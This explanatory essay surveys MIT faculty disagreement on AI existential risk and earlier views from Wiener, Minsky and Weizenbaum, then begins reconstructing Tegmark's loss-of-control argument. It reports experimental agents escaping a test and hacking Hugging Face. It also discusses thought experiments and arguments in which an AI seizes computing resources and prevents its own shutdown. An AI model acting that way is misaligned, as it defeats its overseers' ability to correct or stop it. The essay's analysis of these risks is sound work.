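# Divergent Views on AI Existential Risk among MIT Faculty

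## The people, their positions and the claims in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have taken opposing public positions on it. Max Tegmark, a physicist, campaigns to ban the most powerful kind of AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thinks that forecasts of such a catastrophe misjudge how fast technology develops. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson are more concerned about jobs, productivity and concentrated power than about a machine takeover. The five disagree on several questions but agree on some where one would expect them to differ.

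### Three groups of professors

Tegmark, a professor of physics, spent his first 25 years in research mainly on cosmology and quantum information, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark*. He now works mostly on the physics of intelligence, using methods from physics to understand brains and AI systems. He co-founded and heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In a July 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he argued that whoever wins the race to build machines far smarter than people "will lose and take the rest of the world with them". He holds that nobody should build such machines until there is good reason to think they are safe. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics and longtime MIT faculty member, signed the institute's call for a prohibition, according to *Prominent Scientists,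 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

Rodney Brooks is the Panasonic Professor of Robotics, emeritus. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, between 1997 and 2007. His biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, also lists three robotics companies he helped found, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He has worked in AI since January 1976, when he became a graduate student. He holds that AI is bringing real change, but that most forecasters expect it much too soon because they keep making the same few mistakes.

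Acemoglu is an Institute Professor, the highest rank on the MIT faculty. Autor is a labor economist in the economics department, and Johnson teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson presented a joint paper in Washington, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026). They hold that AI can either raise the value of human expertise or displace it, that companies and governments choose which, and that the United States is choosing badly.

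### What the words mean

Much of the argument runs on a handful of terms, and people who use the same term sometimes have different things in mind.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across virtually all cognitive work. Tegmark uses roughly this definition when he speaks of AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human. He said in July that AI had not reached that level, and cited a paper he co-wrote that put the OpenAI model GPT-4 at 27% of the way there and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and defined AGI for them as AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A system that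 did better research than any chemist but handled ordinary office work badly could meet Field's definition but not Tegmark's. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore only be using different definitions.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release uses "most" instead of "essentially all", which is a much easier threshold to meet. The stricter wording matters more because it appears beside the text people signed.

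Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An AI system can misbehave without reaching that point. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one) had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tegmark called this a canary in the coal mine but granted that it did no enormous harm. He takes it as a warning that people could lose control of AI, not as a case in which they already had.

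Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) extends the word to unethical and illegal behavior and asks whose objectives should count, a question that matters a lot to him. A system that does exactly what its owner wants at the expense of the owner's workers is aligned in the narrow sense, but an economist worried about power may consider it a worse problem than a misaligned one.

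In October 2026, Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether the trouble with current AI is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", by which he means capability warped by bad training. He proposed this question as a crux, meaning one whose answer would change a person's conclusion, and he thinks the right policy depends on it. The economist Gans replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about this combination. If Gans is right, the question cannot be the crux between the two sides because it doesn't separate them.

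### Five claims inside one sentence

"AI is an existential risk" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least five:

1. People can build AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive work.
2. They will do so soon, in years or perhaps a couple of decades.
3. Such AI would be hard to control.
4. Losing control of it would be catastrophic, possibly to the point of extinction.
5. The danger justifies drastic measures now, such as a legal ban.

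Tegmark accepts all of them. He relies on the leaders of AI companies for his view of timing, and said most of them expect AGI within about two years, though some allow five. Those leaders know their own systems best, but they also use such forecasts to raise money, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Brooks mainly disputes the timing. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) separates four speeds: how fast new research ideas appear, how fast hype builds, how fast companies deploy a technology at scale, and how fast the economy changes as a result. He thinks many people see one of these moving quickly and assume the others will keep pace. A physicist who fears a superintelligent system inside one company's data center doesn't need the technology to have spread through the economy first. Brooks's argument about deployment bears on that fear only if the system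 would have to act through robots, factories and institutions that take decades to change.

Acemoglu doubts that AGI will arrive soon and that it would be hard to control. He explained the first doubt in a July 2026 essay, available in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He argues there that AI is still far from the reliability and generality needed to take over whole jobs, and that organizations absorb any complex technology step by step. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he said that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". His modest economic forecast therefore depends in part on AGI not arriving soon, and evidence that it was about to arrive ought to change both his timeline and his forecast.

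Acemoglu wrote in October that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". The condition matters because he thinks the leading laboratories train their models badly at present, and he compares the results to cars with faulty brakes. Tegmark could accept Acemoglu's sentence and reply that nothing forces the companies to meet the condition. He makes roughly this complaint when he says that the United States regulates sandwich shops more strictly than AI companies.

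Unlike the claims about possibility, timing, control and catastrophe, which are about how the world is or will be, the claim about drastic measures is about what should be done. Whether to ban something depends on those four issues, and also on whether the ban would work and what would happen without it.

Suppose two professors agree that superintelligence is possible, near, hard to control and catastrophic if it escapes control. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the present race continues (all figures here are illustrative). One expects an American ban to bring China into a treaty and cut the chance to 3%. The other expects Chinese laboratories to carry on alone with less scrutiny, raising it to 15%. They share every belief about the technology, but one will campaign for the ban and the other against it because they disagree about how Beijing would respond.

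President Trump, asked about the Hugging Face break-in, said he did not want restrictions that would leave the United States second to China. Tegmark calls that a red herring because, he argues, the Chinese government likes being in control and would never let a Chinese company build something able to overthrow it. His argument explains why Beijing might want a limit. On whether Beijing would trust Washington to keep one, he draws an analogy with the nuclear agreements of the Brezhnev and Carter years.

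### Why believers against deniers is the wrong picture

Acemoglu fits badly into a division that has Tegmark believing in the danger and Brooks and the economists denying it. In August 2026 he described the AI debate to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, as a fight between two camps, and refused to join either. He said one camp is so sure AI will be good for everybody that any challenge enrages it. The other denies that AI has any real ability and calls the models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. Acemoglu said a person would need to have their "head in the sand" to believe this now, and he praised the mathematical proofs that AI systems were producing. He also thinks the technology is dangerous, and doubted that liberal democracy could survive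 if half or more of the population lost their work and their sense of being needed.

Tegmark belongs to neither of the camps Acemoglu describes, because people who fear superintelligence expect AI to be very capable and to turn out badly. In a Project Syndicate column that MIT News summarized, Acemoglu called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", but said that rule by superintelligent machines is not the main reason. He is more afraid that AI will weaken people's ability to learn, experiment and find meaning in what they do. In the July essay, he called for less hype and less extreme fear, because he thinks both lead people to build the wrong things.

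Acemoglu doubts that superintelligence is near or that well-trained models would escape, yet he and Wilczek both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. The signers want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. They did not have to affirm either of the claims Acemoglu doubts. The preamble lists human economic obsolescence and disempowerment as concerns alongside extinction, and Acemoglu has his own reasons to dislike the goal of building superintelligence. In July 2026 he wrote on X that the industry's focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". A person who thinks superintelligence is far off and not worth having would also lose little from a ban.

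He made that remark, quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), when he signed another statement, "We Must Act Now". Its signers accept that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Johnson signed too. The two signatures are weak evidence that skeptics are giving way, though The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the* read them that way. The organizers won broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague, as Axios pointed out, and accepting that something "may" happen commits a signer to very little. Acemoglu published his essay predicting slow effects in the same month.

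Brooks also acknowledges both progress and hazards in AI. He wrote in January 2026 that his 2018 forecasts, which many readers had thought very pessimistic, had on the whole been slightly too optimistic. He had also expected some big new thing in AI no earlier than 2023, and he counts large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what form it would take. For the decade to 2036, he predicts that developers will have to surround LLMs with a lot of machinery to keep them "boxed in", and that without better ways of tracing their outputs to their data, some uses will be annoying, stupid or dangerous. Engineers deal with hazards of this kind one deployment at a time, and he gives no sign of thinking that they call for a halt.

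### What these professors can tell us about MIT

These faculty members all speak for themselves, and MIT has taken no publicly known side in the dispute. The few who speak out are not a representative sample of a faculty of roughly a thousand. Professors with strong and unusual views have more reason to write columns and give interviews than colleagues who are unsure, and journalists call those who have already been on television. The majority, who have not spoken publicly, might lean in any direction.

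No survey of MIT faculty opinion on AI risk has come to light. MIT researchers did run a related study with the University of Queensland. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), it asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rank AI risks and to judge who is most vulnerable and who should be responsible. The respondents were international experts, so their answers don't show what MIT's own professors think.

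The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and half of those who answered said 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an existential-risk perspective for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the figure is too high for the whole field, though nobody knows by how much. A poll at MIT would have the same problem, and if its only question were about the odds of catastrophe, it might well count Acemoglu as a skeptic and miss that he signed the call for a ban.

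## Wiener, Minsky and Weizenbaum on the dangers of thinking machines

MIT professors argued about dangerous machines decades before the present dispute. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory that Brooks later directed. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first famous chatbot, and people's reactions to it troubled him so much that he became one of AI's fiercest critics.

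Wiener, Minsky and Weizenbaum viewed the dangers of thinking machines differently. Wiener feared that machines would carry out badly stated orders too fast for anyone to correct them. Minsky expected machines to surpass people and succeed them, and mostly looked forward to it. Weizenbaum thought that people should keep certain decisions for themselves even if a computer could make them.

### Wiener on machines that do what they are told

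In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common, comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does.

His evidence against this was a checkers program at IBM. The simplest game-playing programs score each move with fixed weights for things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, then play the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops now and then to review past games, works out which weights would best have matched the wins rather than the losses, and uses those weights from then on. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours the program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. Nobody had written the winning strategy down, so the programmer could not find it by rereading his instructions.

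Wiener thought people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only after it had finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his nerves no longer signal where his limbs are, even though his muscles work. If people cannot correct a machine while it runs, they have to get its goal right before they start it. Wiener wrote that they had better be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

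Of Wiener's examples, nuclear war worried him most. No machine could learn to fight one from experience, because enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first, so its programmers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could make so many unsalable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier.

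The bottle factory doesn't fit the part of the argument about speed. Bottles pile up slowly, and the owner could have corrected the machine if he had looked in the warehouse at any time in those six months. Wiener allowed for this kind of failure in an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". So even an ordinary machine can do this damage if its owner trusts it too much.

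Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. He retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought that automation would carry out instructions as literally as the talisman granted wishes. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something looks wrong. They lose the chance to turn back if engineers build all the checking into the machine and nobody can inspect it until the end.

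He also doubted that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, would be enough. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself rather than explode, but only because engineers already know that pumps can explode. Wiener thought such devices were of very little use against a danger nobody had yet recognized, and gave the extermination of the human race as an example.

Wiener's analogy with magic is much weaker today, because machines needn't be literal-minded. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and will usually understand that someone who asks for £200 doesn't want a son to die for it. The problem remains, though, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue the target its training rewarded. Some people interpret the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 this way.

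### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, rejected Wiener's conclusions in a refutation published in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, produces only what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

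Arthur Samuel's objection is a good answer to part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared machines to slaves. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together, and many clever Greek slaves must have ended up controlling their Roman masters. He concluded that the dominance of machines, which the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted a century earlier, was coming nearer. But a slave manipulates his master because he has wishes of his own, and Wiener never explained where a checkers program would get any.

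But Wiener's bottle factory could bankrupt its owner without having a will of its own, even if everything Samuel said about machines were true. The owner specified maximum output and got it. The danger Wiener describes comes from the difference between what a programmer specifies and what he wants, and Samuel's principle guarantees only that the machine follows the specification.

Samuel himself later supplied evidence that Wiener's warnings had never depended on machines having a will. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel took the line as a sign of complacency, which Wiener later gave up for an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. The line also fairly summarizes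 the argument about the bottle factory.

In the same comments, Samuel wrote that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, and the fully automatic factory had still not arrived. This is a stronger argument than the one about genies, but Wiener had warned against giving learning machines control over irreversible actions, and hardly anyone had done so by 1981. The good safety record up to then is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous it would be to give them that control.

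Samuel's claim that nothing comes out except what went in is also less convincing now. Engineers make a language model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights. They don't specify the model's intentions one by one, and nobody can simply read its aims off the weights. Whatever comes out was still somewhere in the training, but that is no longer reassuring, because the engineers don't know everything that went in.

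### Wiener's letter to the autoworkers

Eleven years before the exchange with Samuel, Wiener had written to Walter Reuther, the head of the American autoworkers' union, about a different danger. A large corporation had asked Wiener for advice on automatic control equipment. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) explained what he would have told the company. An inexpensive, fast computer could take readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, use them to control machinery, and check the results with further sensors. Wiener wrote that such equipment would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line as an example.

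Wiener thought the unemployment this caused could only be disastrous under the existing industrial system. He turned the corporation down, but he knew that his refusal alone would achieve little because others would soon have the same idea. He therefore proposed that the union get ahead of the corporations, help make the machines, and direct the profits to an organization that would benefit labor. If Reuther preferred to suppress the technology altogether, Wiener offered to support that too. His economic argument was that anyone who competes with slave labor must accept the conditions of slave labor, whether the slaves are human or mechanical.

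Wiener guessed that the crisis would come in 10 to 20 years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace mobilized workers quickly. The Korean War began ten months later, and American unemployment fell to about 3%. Because the mobilization was only partial, this wasn't a conclusive test of the two-year forecast, but the longer forecast also did poorly. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Over longer periods and across the whole economy, however, automation doesn't seem to have raised unemployment nearly as much as Wiener feared. His approach to the labor leaders never led to the planning he wanted.

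Wiener combined the two worries in an essay that The New York Times requested in 1949 but didn't print. He predicted that machines would do what people actually asked for, even where they should have asked for something else, as Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* recounts. In the same draft he warned of an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". The first danger is a machine that fails its owner, and the second is one that serves its owner perfectly while harming workers. Tegmark's worry is close to the first and Acemoglu's to the second, and Wiener saw no need to choose between them. He did have different remedies in mind, though. Stating a machine's purpose more carefully would not help an assembly worker whose employer already knew exactly what he wanted.

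### Minsky and the machines that inherit the Earth

Minsky expected machines to become more intelligent than people. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay from the late 1960s, quotes him as saying that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as humans "and then stop". He added that people might not be able to keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to".

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) described the limits of the human body and mind. Better medicine had raised the average life span, he wrote, but the maximum had stayed at around 115 years. On the mind, he cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had reviewed many memory experiments and found that people take in and keep no more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, a person learning for 12 hours a day for 100 years would retain about three billion bits, less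 than a compact disc holds.

Minsky proposed that people replace their failing body parts, and eventually their brains. He argued that a copy of a brain wouldn't have to reproduce every detail, only enough of what each part does to have the right effects on the other parts. He expected nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, to make this practical. A million construction machines that each placed a thousand parts a second could assemble a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. The new minds might think a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem to them about as long as a year. Minsky dismissed philosophers' claims that machines must lack some vital spark.

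Minsky answered the question in his title, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", with "Yes, but they will be our children." He took the idea of "mind-children" from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and saw little sense in setting "us" against "them".

Minsky's view implies that a world of thriving machines and no humans could be a success, provided that the machines carried on something worth having. He wrote that our job was to see that the long struggle of evolution did not end in "meaningless waste". His view conflicts with the usual account of existential risk, which treats human extinction as a catastrophe whatever comes afterward. Two people could therefore agree on every prediction about AI and disagree about whether such a world would be a disaster.

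The middle of Minsky's essay is weak because it moves between two kinds of future without marking the change. In one, a living person replaces her own parts over many years and still exists at the end. In the other, people build new minds from scratch. The first sounds like medicine, and someone who wants to live for 500 years might well choose it. The second benefits people already alive only if the new minds care about them. Calling these minds children makes that sound likely, but human children share their parents' biology and grow up under their care, and someone would have to build something into the machines that served the same purpose. Minsky saw part of this problem. He asked what mind-children should know, how many there should be, and who should decide, and he admitted that no one could answer these questions with any existing system of ethics.

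Minsky also assumed that everyone would be free to choose. When he tried out his ideas on audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. This worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. A reader could equally take the poll as a warning that most people didn't want the future he was offering.

### Wishes, and the Riemann hypothesis

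Ten years earlier, Minsky had been much less relaxed. Minsky (1984) wrote an afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's story about people who live partly inside a computer network. He predicted that programmers would stop spelling out procedures and would instead tell computers what they wanted, leaving "intention-understanding programs" to write the code. Many people program much like this today. Minsky saw three risks in it.

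Minsky took the first risk from the same stories that Wiener had used, including "The Monkey's Paw". People who leave the choice of means to a servant may find out too late that the servant misunderstood the goal. The second risk is more fundamental than any that Wiener raised. Minsky thought that our wishes are mixed and contradictory, so there may be no clear intention for the machine to get right. He joked that a sensible person would use the first wish to ask the genie what to wish for. In his view, Wiener flattered people by writing as though they have a real purpose and merely fail to express it.

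Minsky called the third risk the ultimate one. People would be tempted to build goal-achieving programs that could make themselves increasingly powerful, partly to avoid having to work out what they want. He wrote that the slightest accident of careless design could lead such machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. If he still believed this in 1994, the robot "children" he expected to inherit the Earth might be the result of an accident, a problem his essay from that year leaves unanswered.

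The best-known thought experiment attributed to Minsky combines these worries. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky once imagined that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job. The story isn't in the 1984 afterword, where one might expect to find it, and may have changed in the retelling.

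More computing power improves the program's chances of achieving its goal, which gives no weight to anything else, including the people using the electricity. Taking over the world's computers is therefore a sensible intermediate step, and so is preventing anyone from switching the program off. The program doesn't need malice, or even a will in Samuel's sense, for any of this. Samuel himself accepted that a machine could derive subsidiary intentions from the goal its programmer had given it, and the takeover is one of them.

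In November 2026 an AI system did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The archive he released also proves a more general version of the conjecture. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the archive as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original conjecture. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody reported that Claude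 had tried to take over any computers.

This does refute one careless version of the story, in which great mathematical ability automatically brings dangerous behavior with it. A machine can be good enough to help settle the Riemann hypothesis without being one that would seize the planet to do it.

It is much weaker evidence about the machine Minsky imagined. That program works alone, pursues only the answer, and both needs more resources and can get them. Claude worked with a mathematician who chose the direction, and they could solve the problem with the computers they had, so Claude had no reason to acquire more. Few people who take the thought experiment seriously would have predicted trouble in November. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one of them had put the chance of an uneventful proof at 99% and a skeptic had put it at 99.99%. The uneventful proof would then favor the skeptic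 by a factor of only about 1.01, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

The proof bears more directly on Wiener. He warned in 1960 that people might not understand how a machine had done its task until long after it was done, and that has happened here. Alpöge tried to produce a version that humans could read and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians can trust the result anyway because Lean checks the steps for them. People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code really was the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. That is Wiener's question about whether the purpose put into the machine is the one people wanted.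 In mathematics, experts can settle it by reading some definitions carefully, but nobody can write a definition of what a country wants from a war, or a patient from a therapist, that a computer could check.

### Weizenbaum and the decisions people should keep

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program with almost no intelligence that he wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It searched each sentence a user typed for keywords, matched the sentence against a stored pattern, swapped the pronouns, and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If a user types "I am unhappy with my job", a program of this kind can find the pattern "I am" and reply "How long have you been unhappy with your job?" When ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum's most famous script for it imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back, because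 such a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without sounding stupid.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described three reactions to his program ELIZA that shocked him. Some psychiatrists thought the program could grow into an automatic form of therapy, and one group wrote that a computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour. People who used ELIZA quickly became attached to it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Finally, many people believed ELIZA showed how computers could understand language in general, although he had written that no general solution to that problem was possible.

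Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right, but he argued that people ought not to give them such tasks. He distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can write down as a procedure for applying a rule to the facts. Choosing takes judgment, which in Weizenbaum's view a person acquires by living a human life, with a body, a childhood, other people and the prospect of death. A judge who sentences a thief draws on all of that and answers for the result. A computer might arrive at the same sentence, but Weizenbaum thought it would always do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

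Wiener similarly wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* about "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they can blame a machine for a terrible decision. He expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience this way. Weizenbaum described a real case. During the secret American bombing of Cambodia, the military fed false reports of the raids into the Pentagon's computers, and senior officials believed the printouts. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained afterward that they had become slaves to the computers. The computers had not malfunctioned, and a ban on superintelligence would not have applied to them.

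### McCarthy's attack on Weizenbaum

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, appears in the book as an opponent. Weizenbaum quotes him as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was that they know nothing we cannot tell it. His review, "An Unreasonable Book" (1976), called Weizenbaum's work moralistic and incoherent.

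McCarthy's main complaint was political. Weizenbaum had written that some uses of computers were obscene and that decent scientists shouldn't work on them, but he gave no clear test for identifying them. McCarthy thought that moralizing that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by whoever has the power to enforce it, and he was frightened that officials might stop research because it offended somebody's view of humanity. He thought automatic therapy would be moral if it cured people, but that computer science wasn't capable of it.

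He had a point that Weizenbaum offered no test for weighing a project's harms against its benefits. Weizenbaum opposed research on speech recognition, which he expected to make it easier for governments to listen in on conversations. It has done so, but it also lets deaf people read live captions and people who cannot use their hands write letters. A rule that stopped the research because of the eavesdropping would have prevented these other uses too.

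McCarthy and Weizenbaum mostly didn't address each other's arguments about delegation. McCarthy evaluated an automatic therapist or judge by its results. Suppose a program sentenced the wrong person in 2% of cases and human judges did so in 5% (again, invented figures). McCarthy's standard favors the program, but Weizenbaum would still have refused to use it. He needed a reason strong enough to justify the extra wrongful convictions. His claim that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human concerns isn't enough, because he asserted it far more than he argued for it. The experience with ELIZA showed that people trust machines too readily, but it had no bearing on whether a better machine could judge well.

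The part of Weizenbaum's case that survives McCarthy's review is about responsibility. A defendant can appeal against a judge's reasons, and the public can remove a judge who abuses the office. If a court lets a program decide sentences and nobody can follow its reasoning, people lose those powers even if the program makes fewer mistakes. They may not get them back once judges have forgotten how to do the work. McCarthy could answer that programs should be built to give reasons for their decisions and that the law should protect the right to appeal. That would meet much of the objection, but only if people read the reasons. Weizenbaum had reason to doubt that they would, because he had watched his own secretary confide in a program that she knew understood nothing.

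## The argument that superintelligence would escape human control

MIT physicists made their first joint public statement on the dangers of AI in a newspaper article on May 1, 2014. Tegmark and Wilczek wrote it with the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, while a film about a superintelligent machine was playing in cinemas. In the article, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than human brains do, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had realized in 1965. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while its long-term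 impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all.

The article doesn't explain why a clever machine would resist its makers. Tegmark supplied a reason in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) and in later essays and interviews. Put in order, his case has five premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, and it doesn't depend on biology.
2. Machines can come to exceed people in it.
3. A machine with almost any open-ended goal will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal.
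4. Nobody has a reliable method for controlling a system far more capable than its overseers.
5. Competition pushes companies to build such systems anyway.

If all five are true, people will probably lose control of AI unless somebody stops the race.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* defines intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals", which requires neither consciousness nor living cells. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he called the word "complex" deliberately vague. To show that information doesn't depend on any particular material, he follows an emailed document from a magnetized hard drive through radio waves and laser pulses to molecules on paper, in a passage the guide quotes. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) calls the opposite view "carbon chauvinism" and invites anyone who holds it to name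 the tasks that AI will never be able to do.

Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, objects that Tegmark treats the brain as equivalent to today's computers, which separate hardware completely from software. The objection weakens Tegmark's account of people more than his argument about machines. Claude didn't have to work like a brain to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a machine that reached human results by some other route would be just as hard to control. The appeal to physics is weaker than it sounds, because the absence of a physical law against a machine doesn't show how hard it is to build. The progress of the past few years is much better evidence of that.

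The economist Robin Hanson criticized a different part of the argument in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias. *Life 3.0* opens with a story about a small team whose AI is good only at programming AI systems. The AI redesigns itself four times in five hours, reads and writes like a person within three days, and enables its makers to take over the world some months later. Hanson thought the story assumed that a machine could first become generally intelligent and then apply that intelligence to any task with little data. Human students, by contrast, mostly learn particular skills and are famously bad at applying them to even a slightly different exam question.

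*The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, makes a similar point using the example of Bobby Fischer, whose belief in wild conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. An AI might likewise be brilliant at its job but bad at taking over the world, which nobody trained it to do. A reply on the same page is that companies will train AI in most of the skills needed for a takeover, including strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organizations.

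The reply is a good one. To escape control, a machine has to beat its overseers at only a few things, such as planning, deception and breaking into computers, even if it is worse than they are at other things. It needn't be ahead of people on a single scale of intelligence. Hanson's objection does weaken the claim about speed. If abilities arrive one at a time, engineers get more warnings and more chances to react than the team's rivals had in Tegmark's story. Tegmark still expects fast progress. He told Democracy Now! that once AI is better than any human at making AI, each version would build the next, and he wants a "red line" against this.

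### Whether trained systems have goals of the needed kind

The premise about subgoals generalizes Minsky's story of the program that seizes the Earth's resources to settle a conjecture. Tegmark stresses that the machine needn't be evil or conscious to be dangerous. People drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos, because they had other plans for its habitat and horns. He thinks humans would most likely die in the same way, as a side effect they couldn't predict.

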